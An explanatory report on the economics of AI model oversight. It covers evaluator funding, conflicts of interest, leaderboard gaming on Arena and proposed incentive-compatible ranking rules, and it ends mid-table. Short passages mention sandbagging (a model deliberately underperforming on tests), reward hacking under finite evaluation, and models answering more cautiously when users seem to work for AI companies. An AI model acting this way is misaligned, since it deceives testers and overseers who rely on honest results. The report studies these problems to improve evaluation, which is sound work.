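# Incentives in the oversight of large AI models: how competition shapes what is measured, and designs for honest evaluation

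## Who tests large AI models, and what incentive compatibility means

Large AI models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text, images and other data, and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on their own. A developer is a company that trains and releases these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters, but nobody can yet reliably predict how a model will behave by inspecting them. So people find out what a model can do, and whether it is fit to sell, mostly by testing it. Oversight means all this checking, from rating single answers to auditing whole companies. An evaluator is any person or organisation that tests a model or examines a developer's safety practices.

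Developers do most of the testing that reaches the public. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps the tests that developers cited in 75 system cards, the documents released with a new model that describe its tests and safeguards. Of 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The count covers only what companies and evaluators disclose, so the share among all tests could differ. A company that tests its own product has a stake in the result, and an outside evaluator it invites may have one too.

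### The parties and their money

Testing involves seven groups, with different interests and different sources of income.

| Party | What it wants from tests | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Good scores, early warning of faults, no delay to release | Customers and investors |
| Evaluator | Access to models, sound findings, further work | Donors, governments and, in some cases, developers |
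| Benchmark maker | Wide use of its tests | Donors and paying clients |
| Data supplier | Repeat orders | Mostly developers |
| Customer | A model that works on its own tasks, without the cost of checking | Its own business |
| Insurer | An accurate estimate of likely losses | Premiums |
| Government | Public safety, and an industry that grows | Taxes |

A developer has conflicting incentives about testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for a company to welcome rigorous outside testing: it can catch faults before they cause costly incidents, reassure business and government customers, and provide evidence in court. But the company also competes on capability and speed, and the paper describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so a launch can go ahead.

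Outside evaluators are funded by both philanthropy and payments from developers. METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a large amount of free model access that those companies provide. An evaluator can therefore take no money from developers and still depend on them for access it cannot work without. *Funders*, from the benchmark maker Epoch AI, lists an October 2026 grant of $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

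Data suppliers depend much more on developers for their income. They recruit specialists to teach models and grade their answers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that civil rights attorneys are offered that rate. One such supplier, Mercor, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese news article that relays figures from The Information. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. It also sells evaluation, and PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that it now offers to evaluate AI agents for ordinary businesses. Those businesses would be buying judgements about models from a firm that earns most of its income from the models' developers.

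Customers would mostly prefer to rely on someone else's test, since few have the staff to run their own. Insurers have a direct interest in accuracy because they lose money when they misjudge a risk, but some have responded to the uncertainty by excluding AI-related harm from their policies. Governments run their own test bodies. Brundage and colleagues put the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) at over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and guess that there are only a few hundred full-time specialised safety evaluators worldwide. A government can also license private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to do the checking.

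### What each kind of test can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, for comparing models. If two models attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, the scores show which one solves more of them. The higher-scoring model may still do worse at a particular customer's work, and the scores are misleading if the questions were in the training data.

Evaluators use capability tests to try to find the most a model can do, often in areas where the ability itself is dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems. They vary the prompts, give the model tools and sometimes train it further, a process called elicitation. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because testers with more time or deeper access might have succeeded.

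A safety test examines what a model tends to do and whether its safeguards hold, such as whether it deceives its user or whether an attacker can persuade it to do things it is meant to refuse. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Models may also behave differently depending on who seems to be testing them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which the nonprofit Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied only who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. AISI states that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a critical essay, uses this admission to argue that tests which can find danger but never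 establish safety leave the public to prove that a model is dangerous, when the developer ought to prove that it is safe.

An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. Auditors can examine matters that tests of a model don't cover, such as who may copy its parameters or who can overrule the safety team. Their conclusions depend on the standard and on their access, and Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard yet existed for a rigorous AI audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, the top two of which are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level.

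These results mean little without their context. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists what a reader needs: the auditor's identity, the scope, the method, the resources and access, the integrity of the process, and any review of the work. Designing a test, running it and interpreting the result are also separate jobs. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues draw this distinction in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, though they concede that the boundaries blur. For example, an outside evaluator may run a test that the developer designed, and the developer may then decide what the result means.

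### One model from training to release

Suppose a developer trains a new model over several months. Specialists from a data supplier grade its answers, and the developer trains it further on those grades. Staff also run benchmarks on checkpoints, which are saved versions of the unfinished model, and outsiders seldom see the results. If a checkpoint scores poorly in a subject, the developer may buy more data in that subject or train for longer.

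The developer may use the model internally, for example on its own software, before anyone else can use it. A bad test result could delay or restrict that use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) observes that third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces before public release. Outsiders have therefore had little part in decisions about internal use. An embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer with access to internal systems or staff, can see more. METR piloted this arrangement at Anthropic in March 2026.

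The tests with the most formal weight are those in the safety frameworks that leading developers publish. These policies specify dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards each level requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the relevant steps from OpenAI's framework. A first round of tests indicates whether the model has crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group can then ask for a "Deep Dive", which may include laboratory studies or outside experts. OpenAI works with third parties on independent tests only if it decides the release warrants them, and only "when available and feasible".

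Test results before launch can lead to stronger safeguards, a narrower release or a delay. Outside evaluators usually have a few weeks at most to test a model, and often only days. Even so, Brundage and colleagues credit AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with finding safety problems that developers fixed before launch.

When a model is released, the developer writes the system card and chooses which results to include. Customers choose between models partly on benchmark scores and on leaderboards where users vote for the better of two answers. An insurer may use the results to set a premium, and a government may use them to demand changes. The developer keeps updating the model after release, often without a new outside test, so the published results gradually stop describing the version in use. Until release, the developer makes nearly every decision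 that a test could change, except in the few places where the law intervenes.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists call the difficulty that runs through this sequence a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more and wants something else. Both conditions matter. If customers could see everything the developer sees, they would notice a false claim at once, so a difference in aims would do little harm. The developer's private knowledge would also do little harm if the developer wanted the same thing as its customers.

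The customer is a principal and the developer is its agent. The developer is in turn the principal of its data supplier, which relies on contractors and cannot fully observe how carefully they work. An outside evaluator is in an especially awkward position because it serves two principals: the public, which wants an accurate finding, and the developer, which controls access and sometimes pays. Thurnherr and colleagues note that an evaluator whose survival depends on continued demand from developers has reason to produce favourable assessments. Their argument identifies a motive but does not measure how often evaluators act on it.

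*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the analysis to the models themselves. A model that deliberately underperforms on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, is like an agent who hides knowledge from a principal, with the tester as the principal. The paper proposes the remedy economists use for people, mechanism design, which means designing rules that lead self-interested parties to do what the designer wants.

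### Incentive compatibility

A rule is incentive-compatible if each party does best for itself by acting honestly. Applied to reports, this means that an honest report pays at least as well as any other report. Write *t* for what the agent knows, *r* for what it reports, and *U(r, t)* for what it then earns under the rule. The condition is

*U(t, t) ≥ U(r, t)* for every *t* and every *r*.

Suppose a garage charges £40 to inspect a car's brakes and makes £200 profit on each brake repair. If the brakes are worn, the garage earns £240 by saying so and £40 by falsely calling them sound. If the brakes are sound, it earns £40 by saying so and £240 by falsely calling them worn. This payment rule is not incentive compatible, because the garage earns more by lying when the brakes are sound. A driver can safely believe a report of sound brakes, since the garage gives up £200 by making it, but has reason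 to doubt a report of worn brakes.

One fix is to bar the garage that inspects a car from repairing it. The garage then earns £40 whatever it reports, so the rule meets the condition, but only just, since a mechanic who never lifts the car off the ground also earns £40. Paying people this way removes their reason to lie about what they know, but does not give them a reason to find anything out.

Another solution is to let the garage keep doing the repairs but add spot checks. Suppose a reliable second garage re-examines one car in ten before any repair, and a first garage caught making a false report keeps its earnings but pays a fine of *F*. Lying about sound brakes now brings an expected £240 − *F*/10, against £40 for honesty, so the fine must be at least £2,000 to remove the gain from lying. Rarer checks require a larger fine, and at some size the garage could not pay it, so the threat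 would deter less. The calculation also assumes that the second garage is competent and honest, which shifts part of the original problem to that garage.

A rule that passes all of these tests can still reward an honest answer to the wrong question. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a proposal for paying AI agents by results, acknowledges that incentives make an agent respond more strongly to the principal's measurements but do not validate them. The proposal therefore ties payment to verified outcomes, never to the agent's own account of its internal state.

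### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes a worse measure once people use it as a target. Suppose a benchmark score is the sum of a model's general quality and whatever its developer gains by preparing for that test. Model A has a quality of 70 and model B has a quality of 65. If neither developer prepares, the scores are 70 and 65 and the ranking is correct. Then sales begin to depend on the score. A's developer prepares a little and gains 2 points, B's developer prepares a lot and gains 10, and B leads by 75 to 72. Customers who follow the ranking would now choose the weaker model, even though both developers honestly reported their real scores.

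More tests would help, but no number of them may be enough. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses a principal-agent model of an AI system under training. In the model's equilibrium, any finite set of tests leads to reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the tester did not intend. Quality has more aspects than the tests cover, so effort shifts towards the ones they do cover. The result is a theorem about a theoretical model and does not establish how large this shift is in practice. The paper recommends extending test coverage where the risk is highest, since reward hacking cannot be eliminated altogether.

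Audits have the same problem. When auditors work from a fixed list of criteria, companies learn to satisfy the list. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law in warning that audits can become box-ticking, and they propose combining standard evidence requirements with the auditor's professional judgement. Judgement is harder to game than a checklist but also harder for outsiders to verify, so the auditor's own incentives matter more.

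### Where the distortion enters

Incentives can distort what evaluators measure. Outsiders with access to non-public information have mostly used it to test models' capabilities and certain tendencies, such as deception, and much less often to examine a company's safety culture or internal controls. Brundage and colleagues attribute this partly to companies' safety claims, which have seldom been specific enough to verify. Developers lose little by keeping these claims vague.

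Incentives also affect who evaluates a model. A developer that can choose its evaluator, set the terms and withhold access to its next model can influence the findings without asking for a particular result, just by favoring evaluators who have been easy to work with.

Selective reporting is when a developer publishes favourable results and leaves out the rest. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports by developers and 248 third-party sources, and found that developers' reporting on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact was sparse and often superficial. Sparse reporting does not prove that a company hid bad results, since the company may never have run the tests. Developers also don't always favour reassuring results. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, contends that they have prominently publicised somewhat alarming capability results because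 a model that looks dangerous also looks powerful.

Fixing one of these distortions can leave the others in place. An independent evaluator may honestly run a badly chosen test, and a developer that publishes all its results will also publish any gamed scores.

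## How public leaderboards reward gaming

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or by users' votes. Arena, the best-known leaderboard that uses votes, began in 2023 at the University of California, Berkeley, as Chatbot Arena and later took the name LMArena. A user asks any question, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or a tie. Because users choose the questions, developers can't simply memorise a fixed list. Developers care about the results because they influence investment. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena's scores.

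### From votes to ranks

Ranking models by their share of wins would favour any model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives every model a single number for its strength. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, the chance that a user prefers A's answer is

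*P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)*

Only the difference between the two models' strengths matters, and equal strengths give each model a 50% chance of winning. Arena chooses the strengths that make its collected votes most probable. With those strengths, the formula predicts as many wins for each model as the model actually had. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when every pair of models has been compared equally often, this method gives the same order as counting wins. The two orders differ only when some models have had harder opponents than others.

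The leading models are close in strength. Hays and colleagues report that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth in only 58% of votes. Inverting the formula gives a strength difference of ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. On the customary scale, borrowed from chess, 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, so this difference is about 56 points. The average gap between adjacent ranks is therefore about three points.

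Luck can easily move a score by more than that. When a model faces evenly matched opponents, the standard error of its score (the typical distance between the measured strength and the true one) is about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires to list a model, and 6 points after 3,000. At the average spacing, an 11-point error moves a model nearly four places.

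### Private tests and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

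"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, found that some developers were testing many unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels and publishing a score only for the one they released. Votes collected between January and March 2025 covered 27 such variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Arena replied that it had published its policy on such tests in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as its systems could handle. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Private testing may therefore have been open to every developer, but large developers used it far more.

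Developers also get data from Arena, because they can keep the questions that users send to models running on the developers' own servers. Developers with more models on the site, or models that appear more often, collect more. Singh and colleagues estimated from shares of votes that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all comparisons. The highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%.

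Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9%, and that a figure of 8.8% in the critics' paper left out open-weight models such as Llama. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. The paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's number. Arena did say that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that the largest companies often have several of them.

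To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of one small model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. They tested each version against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions taken from Arena's users, with another AI model as judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9% as the share of Arena data increased, a relative gain of up to 112%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data improved performance on Arena-like questions without making the model better in general. Some of the advantage may come from repetition, since 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

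Arena answered that the experiment involved no human votes and therefore showed nothing about Arena. Singh and colleagues had noted that rankings on ArenaHard correlate at 98.6% with rankings on Arena. But that correlation holds across models in general, and a model trained on Arena's conversations might do better with the AI judge than with human voters. The 112% improvement also depends on the choice of opponent. In Bradley-Terry terms, the model gained about 204 points. Against an evenly matched opponent, the same gain would have raised its win rate from 50% to 76%, a relative improvement of only about 53%. Even a small part of that gain would considerably improve a model's rank on a leaderboard where 56 points separate first place from twentieth.

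Singh and colleagues also criticised the way Arena retires models. Bradley-Terry can compare two models that have never been matched directly by using their shared opponents, but only if the conditions stay the same. Arena's questions change over time, with growing shares of mathematics, coding and languages other than English. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through such a change altered the order of the whole ranking. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 models that Arena had stopped showing, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

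### Picking the best of many scores

A developer that tests many variants can gain even if none of them is better than the others. Suppose 27 variants have the same true strength, and each measured score is that strength plus a random error with standard deviation *σ*. A given variant has about a 2.3% chance of scoring at least 2*σ* too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 46%. On average, the best of the 27 scores is almost exactly 2*σ* above the true strength.

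The table shows the average number of points gained by publishing only the best of *n* equally good variants, assuming normally distributed errors with the standard errors calculated above.

| Variants tested | Gain in standard deviations | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

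The gain grows slowly with the number of variants, so a developer gets most of it from the first ten. Still, a 22-point gain moves a model up about seven places at the average spacing between ranks.

Arena similarly estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They give a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. Arena complained that the size of the simulated gain followed from a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

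The dispute depends on how much the variants really differ. The Decoder reports the argument that versions of a model often vary in capability, so treating them as equal is unrealistic. Suppose that the true strengths of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the error after 1,000 votes. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 15.6, and the best one is on average 31 points above the middle of the group. Half of that lead is luck, and the other half is a real advantage with Arena's voters that will last however many votes Arena collects.

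Whether this lasting half counts as gaming depends on what the ranking is for. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good for everybody. It does benefit customers who want what Arena's voters want, but it may not benefit customers with other needs, because the developer has picked the variant that suits those voters best, while rivals that tested only one variant could not.

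Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different candidates for a single release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, as expected by chance. That is correct, but it also supports the critics' point because, as Hays and colleagues note, Arena does not award tied ranks, so a difference due to chance still ranks one copy above the other.

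### What Arena changed

Another case brought Arena's rules under scrutiny in 2025, after Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users then found that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had done well in the voting. Meta had labelled the model as experimental, but many users had assumed it was the public version. Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and updated its policies.

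Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules in force in October 2026. A developer that wants an early score on the leaderboard must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, and it marks scores based on votes collected before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

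New votes reduce the gain from selection because they are independent of the luck that helped the winner get selected. Hays and colleagues point out that they remove the gain completely only if Arena leaves the votes from private testing out of the final ranking. If Arena pools old and new votes, some of the gain remains. With 1,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, a 22-point gain from luck would shrink to about 7 points.

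The rules still let a developer test several variants in private, see their scores, and withdraw an unreleased model before its test is complete. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time, but Arena adopted neither proposal. It also gives developers the conversations from tests of their unreleased models to help improve them. New votes therefore reduce the benefit of a lucky score, but developers who test privately still gain an advantage from the data.

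In this exchange, Arena can offer its users models that aren't available elsewhere yet, and developers get scores and conversations in return. Arena's policy describes the exchange but does not state prices or whether developers pay for private tests. *Arena incentives degrade ecological validity*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra, warns that these tests, together with the data Arena publishes, make it easier to learn what Arena's voters like. Models could then score higher on Arena without working better in a customer's own software or support desk.

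### Why copies pay

Hays and colleagues study another way of exploiting luck, one that involves no private testing. They assume that every submitted model appears on the public leaderboard, but that a developer may enter the same model several times under different names. Because a real leaderboard ranks models on a limited number of votes, one copy can come out ahead by luck. More votes reduce this gain by bringing the copies' scores closer together, and with unlimited votes it would disappear.

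Entering several copies of a model helps a developer, who benefits from the best rank and loses little from the worse ones. Hays and colleagues compare each copy to a lottery ticket, because each receives a different random set of votes and so has its own chance of a lucky score. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a one-in-ten chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, there are fourteen entries, and that developer's chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%.

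An extra copy of a model also affects the other models' rankings, because each of them is now compared with the copy too. This may help or hurt the developer. Hays and colleagues prove that with enough models and enough votes per pair, the extra chance of winning outweighs this effect. The proof assumes that the copied model has a real chance of winning some leaderboard that matters to the developer, and that the developer is not already certain to win it. They include narrower leaderboards, such as those for open-weight models or models below a certain price, which explains why developers enter models that could never come first overall.

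To estimate the size of the gain, they took Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true strengths and generated artificial votes from the Bradley-Terry formula. They then entered one to five extra copies of each model in turn and recorded the best rank any copy reached. Some models rose seven places or more with a single extra copy. The gains were largest on specialised leaderboards such as coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average. The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which has more votes per pair, and almost disappeared for the very best and worst models.

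These conditions favor Arena because the simulated voters follow its statistical model exactly. The simulation also ignores the cost of making a copy. Arena lists only publicly available models, so a real developer would have to release and maintain each copy as a product. Near-copies, such as two checkpoints from one training run, would be easier to justify.

### You-Rank-We-Rank

The remedy Hays and colleagues propose makes developers commit themselves in advance. They call it You-Rank-We-Rank, and it has four steps:

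1. Each developer submits its models together with its own ranking of them, from best to worst.
2. The leaderboard collects votes and computes Bradley-Terry scores as usual.
3. For each model, the leaderboard looks at that model's score and the scores of all the models the same developer ranked above it. The lowest of these becomes the model's corrected score.
4. The leaderboard ranks all models by corrected score and settles ties within one developer by that developer's own ranking.

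A model cannot rank above one that its own developer called better. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model with a true strength of 1400 and names one its favourite. By chance, one copy scores 1410 and the other 1390, with each equally likely to get the higher score. The table shows the developer's best score under three rules.

| Scores of favourite and other copy | Arena's rule | Averaging the two when they contradict the developer | You-Rank-We-Rank |
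|---|---|---|---|
| 1410 and 1390 | 1410 | 1410 | 1410 |
| 1390 and 1410 | 1410 | 1400 | 1390 |
| Average | 1410 | 1405 | 1400 |

A single copy would also average 1400, so under You-Rank-We-Rank the developer gains nothing by adding a second. It can't know beforehand which copy will be lucky, and the rule does not let it choose afterwards. The middle column shows why the rule takes the lowest score. A similar scheme for peer review, tried at the machine-learning conference ICML, asks authors to rank their own papers and averages the scores that contradict their ranking. On a leaderboard, averaging would leave half of the gain from copying in place. The rule also doesn't depend on detecting copies, which a developer could disguise with small changes.

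The rule is incentive-compatible up to a small error. Hays and colleagues measure a developer's payoff from 0 to 1, as the share it wins of the leaderboards it cares about, weighted by importance. They state that a developer can gain at most O(1/√*s*) by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once, where *s* is the number of votes per pair. The gain is therefore at most some constant divided by √*s*, so four times as many votes would halve the limit.

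The proof supports only a weaker claim. Its key lemma limits the effect of an extra competitor to *C*/√*m* + *C_m*/√*s*, where *m* is the number of models, *C* is a constant and *C_m* depends on *m*. More votes increase *s*, which shrinks only the second term. The first term shrinks only as more models join, so on a small leaderboard the proof does not rule out some gain, however many votes come in. In the simulations, the gain from copying was close to zero on average, though a few models still rose by about two places.

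You-Rank-We-Rank can also make the ranking more accurate, because developers know things about their models that are not yet reflected in the votes. If developers rank their models correctly, the rule never increases the largest error among the scores. In the simulations, it brought the ranking closer to the true order, often by dozens of swaps between neighbouring models. It still did better than Arena's rule when developers made mistakes, until they had put roughly 300 pairs in the wrong order on a list of about 300 models.

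Some developers would have a reason to rank dishonestly. For example, a developer might have a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight model that could win the open-weight leaderboard. If it honestly ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model also lowers the open model's score, so it does better to rank the open model first. Hays and colleagues offer a variant that applies the correction separately within each leaderboard, and prove that honest ranking is then the best choice for any number of votes, provided the developer enters each model once. However, two models may then appear in opposite orders on different leaderboards. Another variant ignores the developer's ranking wherever the votes already separate two models clearly, which limits the damage from both mistakes and lies.

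Timing is a harder problem, because the proofs assume that all models enter at once, but on Arena they arrive continually. A developer could enter a copy of a model, see its score, enter another copy and rank it above the first, and repeat this until one scored well by chance. A live version would have to restrict such changes, and Hays and colleagues leave its design to future work. They think private testing would help developers learn how to rank their own models, as long as the leaderboard collects new votes afterwards. Under its October 2026 rules, Arena does not ask developers to rank their own models.

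### Preparing for the test

None of these remedies stops a developer from training its model for the leaderboard, as Cohere's researchers did when they trained on Arena conversations. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyses such preparation as a game between a benchmark maker and competing developers. The benchmark maker first fixes the rules of the test. Each developer then decides how much effort to put into preparing, and earns a reward that depends on its rank, minus the cost of that effort.

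A public leaderboard can be modeled as a game between developers. The game has a Nash equilibrium if there is a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. If an equilibrium exists, the leaderboard ranks the models in order of underlying quality. Under the usual rules, however, there is generally no equilibrium.

Suppose model A has a quality of 70 and model B a quality of 68. Each point added by preparation costs £1 million, first place is worth £5 million more than second, and A wins ties. If neither developer prepares, B's developer can buy three points for £3 million and take first place. A's developer then buys one point, which ties the scores and puts A back in first. They continue until B's developer needs five points, which would cost as much as it would gain from first place, so it stops preparing. A's developer then has no reason to keep paying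 for preparation and stops too. B's developer can now buy three points again, so the order on the leaderboard depends on when one checks it.

Chen and colleagues show that a method called tune-before-test can end this cycle. The benchmark maker trains every model on the same small set of examples from the task before scoring them. Preparation has diminishing returns, so after this shared training, each further point takes more work to gain. If each extra point now cost £3 million in the example, B's developer would have to spend £9 million to win a £5 million prize. Neither developer would prepare, and A would stay first. In a case study of one benchmark, the researchers gave each model 3,000 steps of training, after which a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking.

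The result depends on the strong assumptions that a single number can represent a model's quality and that developers know each other's numbers. The benchmark maker must also be able to train every model it ranks. This is straightforward with open-weight models, but training a closed model would need its developer's permission, and developers have less reason to agree the more they would lose from an honest ranking.

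### Whether competition makes models alike

If every developer prepares for the same leaderboard, their models might become more similar. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) study this with another game, in which developers divide their investment among several capabilities, such as mathematics and coding. A developer's payoff is its average win rate against the others minus its costs. Improving a model slightly raises this payoff slightly, with no sudden jump when the model overtakes a rival. The game can therefore settle into an equilibrium if returns to investment diminish fast enough.

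In the model, developers that are equally good at turning money into each capability end up with similar AI systems. A developer that can improve coding more cheaply than its rivals may specialise in coding, but different strengths don't always lead to different systems. In one worked example, two developers with very different technologies produce systems with almost identical capability profiles, because the scoring weights make the same capability worth pursuing for both.

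Raman and colleagues then looked at Arena's records from March 2024 to September 2026, using eight categories of question. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leading model's lead over the tenth shrank by 53%, over the twentieth by 61%, and over the fiftieth by 66%. With the top twenty models squeezed into 39% of their former range, the same lucky boost in score moves a model up about two and a half times as many places.

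The models remained distinct. After allowing for each developer's overall strength and the difficulty of each category, Raman and colleagues found that developers' profiles were about as similar as they would be by chance. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer stayed better or worse than expected in every quarter. For example, Cohere's models were consistently strong in creative writing. The differences narrowed later in the period. Developers also improved most where they were behind. Each additional 10 points behind the best rival was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in the developer's next main model. These findings do not establish that competition on Arena caused the changes, since developers might have worked on the same weaknesses because customers complained about them.

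The way a leaderboard combines results may still affect how varied models become. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies markets where customers can use a router, a program that sends each task to the model best suited to it. As Raman and colleagues summarise the results, ranking by ordinary win rate can push developers towards similar models, while certain weighted win rates can encourage them to specialise. For example, a model that is excellent at legal questions but mediocre at everything else loses most of its comparisons and ranks low. A developer that follows the ordinary win rate therefore has little reason to build it, even though customers with a router would benefit from using it for legal work.

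## Why good tests are undersupplied, and who owns them

A ranking rule can only order models by their test results, and tests become less useful over time. Models learn to solve the easy questions, some answers end up in training data, and somebody has to pay experts to write harder questions. Esposito and Zhang (2026) set out an economic model of this process in *The Benchmark Ceiling* and argue that private test makers will spend too little on renewing their tests. Their economic model also helps explain why a developer might want to own a test.

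### How a test loses its value

In the model, each AI system has a true quality *q* that nobody can observe directly. The public sees only a score *s*:

*s = q + ξ + ε/B*

Here *ξ* is a systematic error, such as the boost a system gets from earlier exposure to the questions, and *ε* is random noise. *B* is the test's validity, or how well it distinguishes leading systems. If *ε* has variance *σ*², noise adds *σ*²/*B*² to the variance of the scores, so halving the validity quadruples that amount. Raising *B* does not reduce *ξ*, so a test can give very precise scores and still favour a developer that saw the questions.

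Validity is a sum over the individual questions:

*B = Σ ω_j · φ(θ_j − c) · (1 − z_j)*

Question *j* has a weight *ω_j* and a difficulty *θ_j*. *z_j*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the question has leaked or developers have trained towards it, and *c* is the capability of the best models. The function *φ* peaks when a question's difficulty matches *c* and falls as difficulty moves away from *c* in either direction, because a question can't separate the leading models if they all get it right or all get it wrong. As models improve, only the hardest questions remain useful.

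New questions can also be too hard. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none, so the benchmark could not rank those four.

Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises increasingly fast with its difficulty. Few experts can write a problem at the limit of what models can do, and hiring many people with less expertise adds easy questions. Esposito and Zhang support this assumption with data on over 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals who do paid AI work. The premium over ordinary pay was about 28 percentage points higher for people doing the hardest quarter of tasks than for those doing the easiest quarter.

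The data come from micro1, a company that recruits and supplies such experts and benefits if buyers believe they are scarce. The wage study is an unpublished manuscript. The pay gap fits the assumption that expertise is scarce, but it does not show how fast the cost of a benchmark question rises, because the tasks include training work as well as test writing.

### Why private makers spend too little

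A good benchmark helps many people who did not pay for it, such as rival developers, customers and regulators. Esposito and Zhang write *α* for the share of the total benefit that the benchmark's maker captures, for example through fees or reputation. The public gains from more work on the benchmark until the added cost equals the added benefit. A private maker stops earlier because it weighs the same added cost against only *α* times the added benefit.

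Suppose an amount of work *I* brings a total benefit of 8√*I* and costs *I*²/2, both in millions of pounds. Extra work adds benefit at a rate of 4/√*I* and cost at a rate of *I*. The best amount for the public is *I* = 2.52, where the two rates are equal. A maker that captures a quarter of the benefit gains at a rate of only 1/√*I*, so it stops at *I* = 1.

| Amount of work | Total benefit (£m) | Cost (£m) | Benefit minus cost (£m) | Maker's profit (£m) |
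|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.52 | 12.7 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 0.0 |

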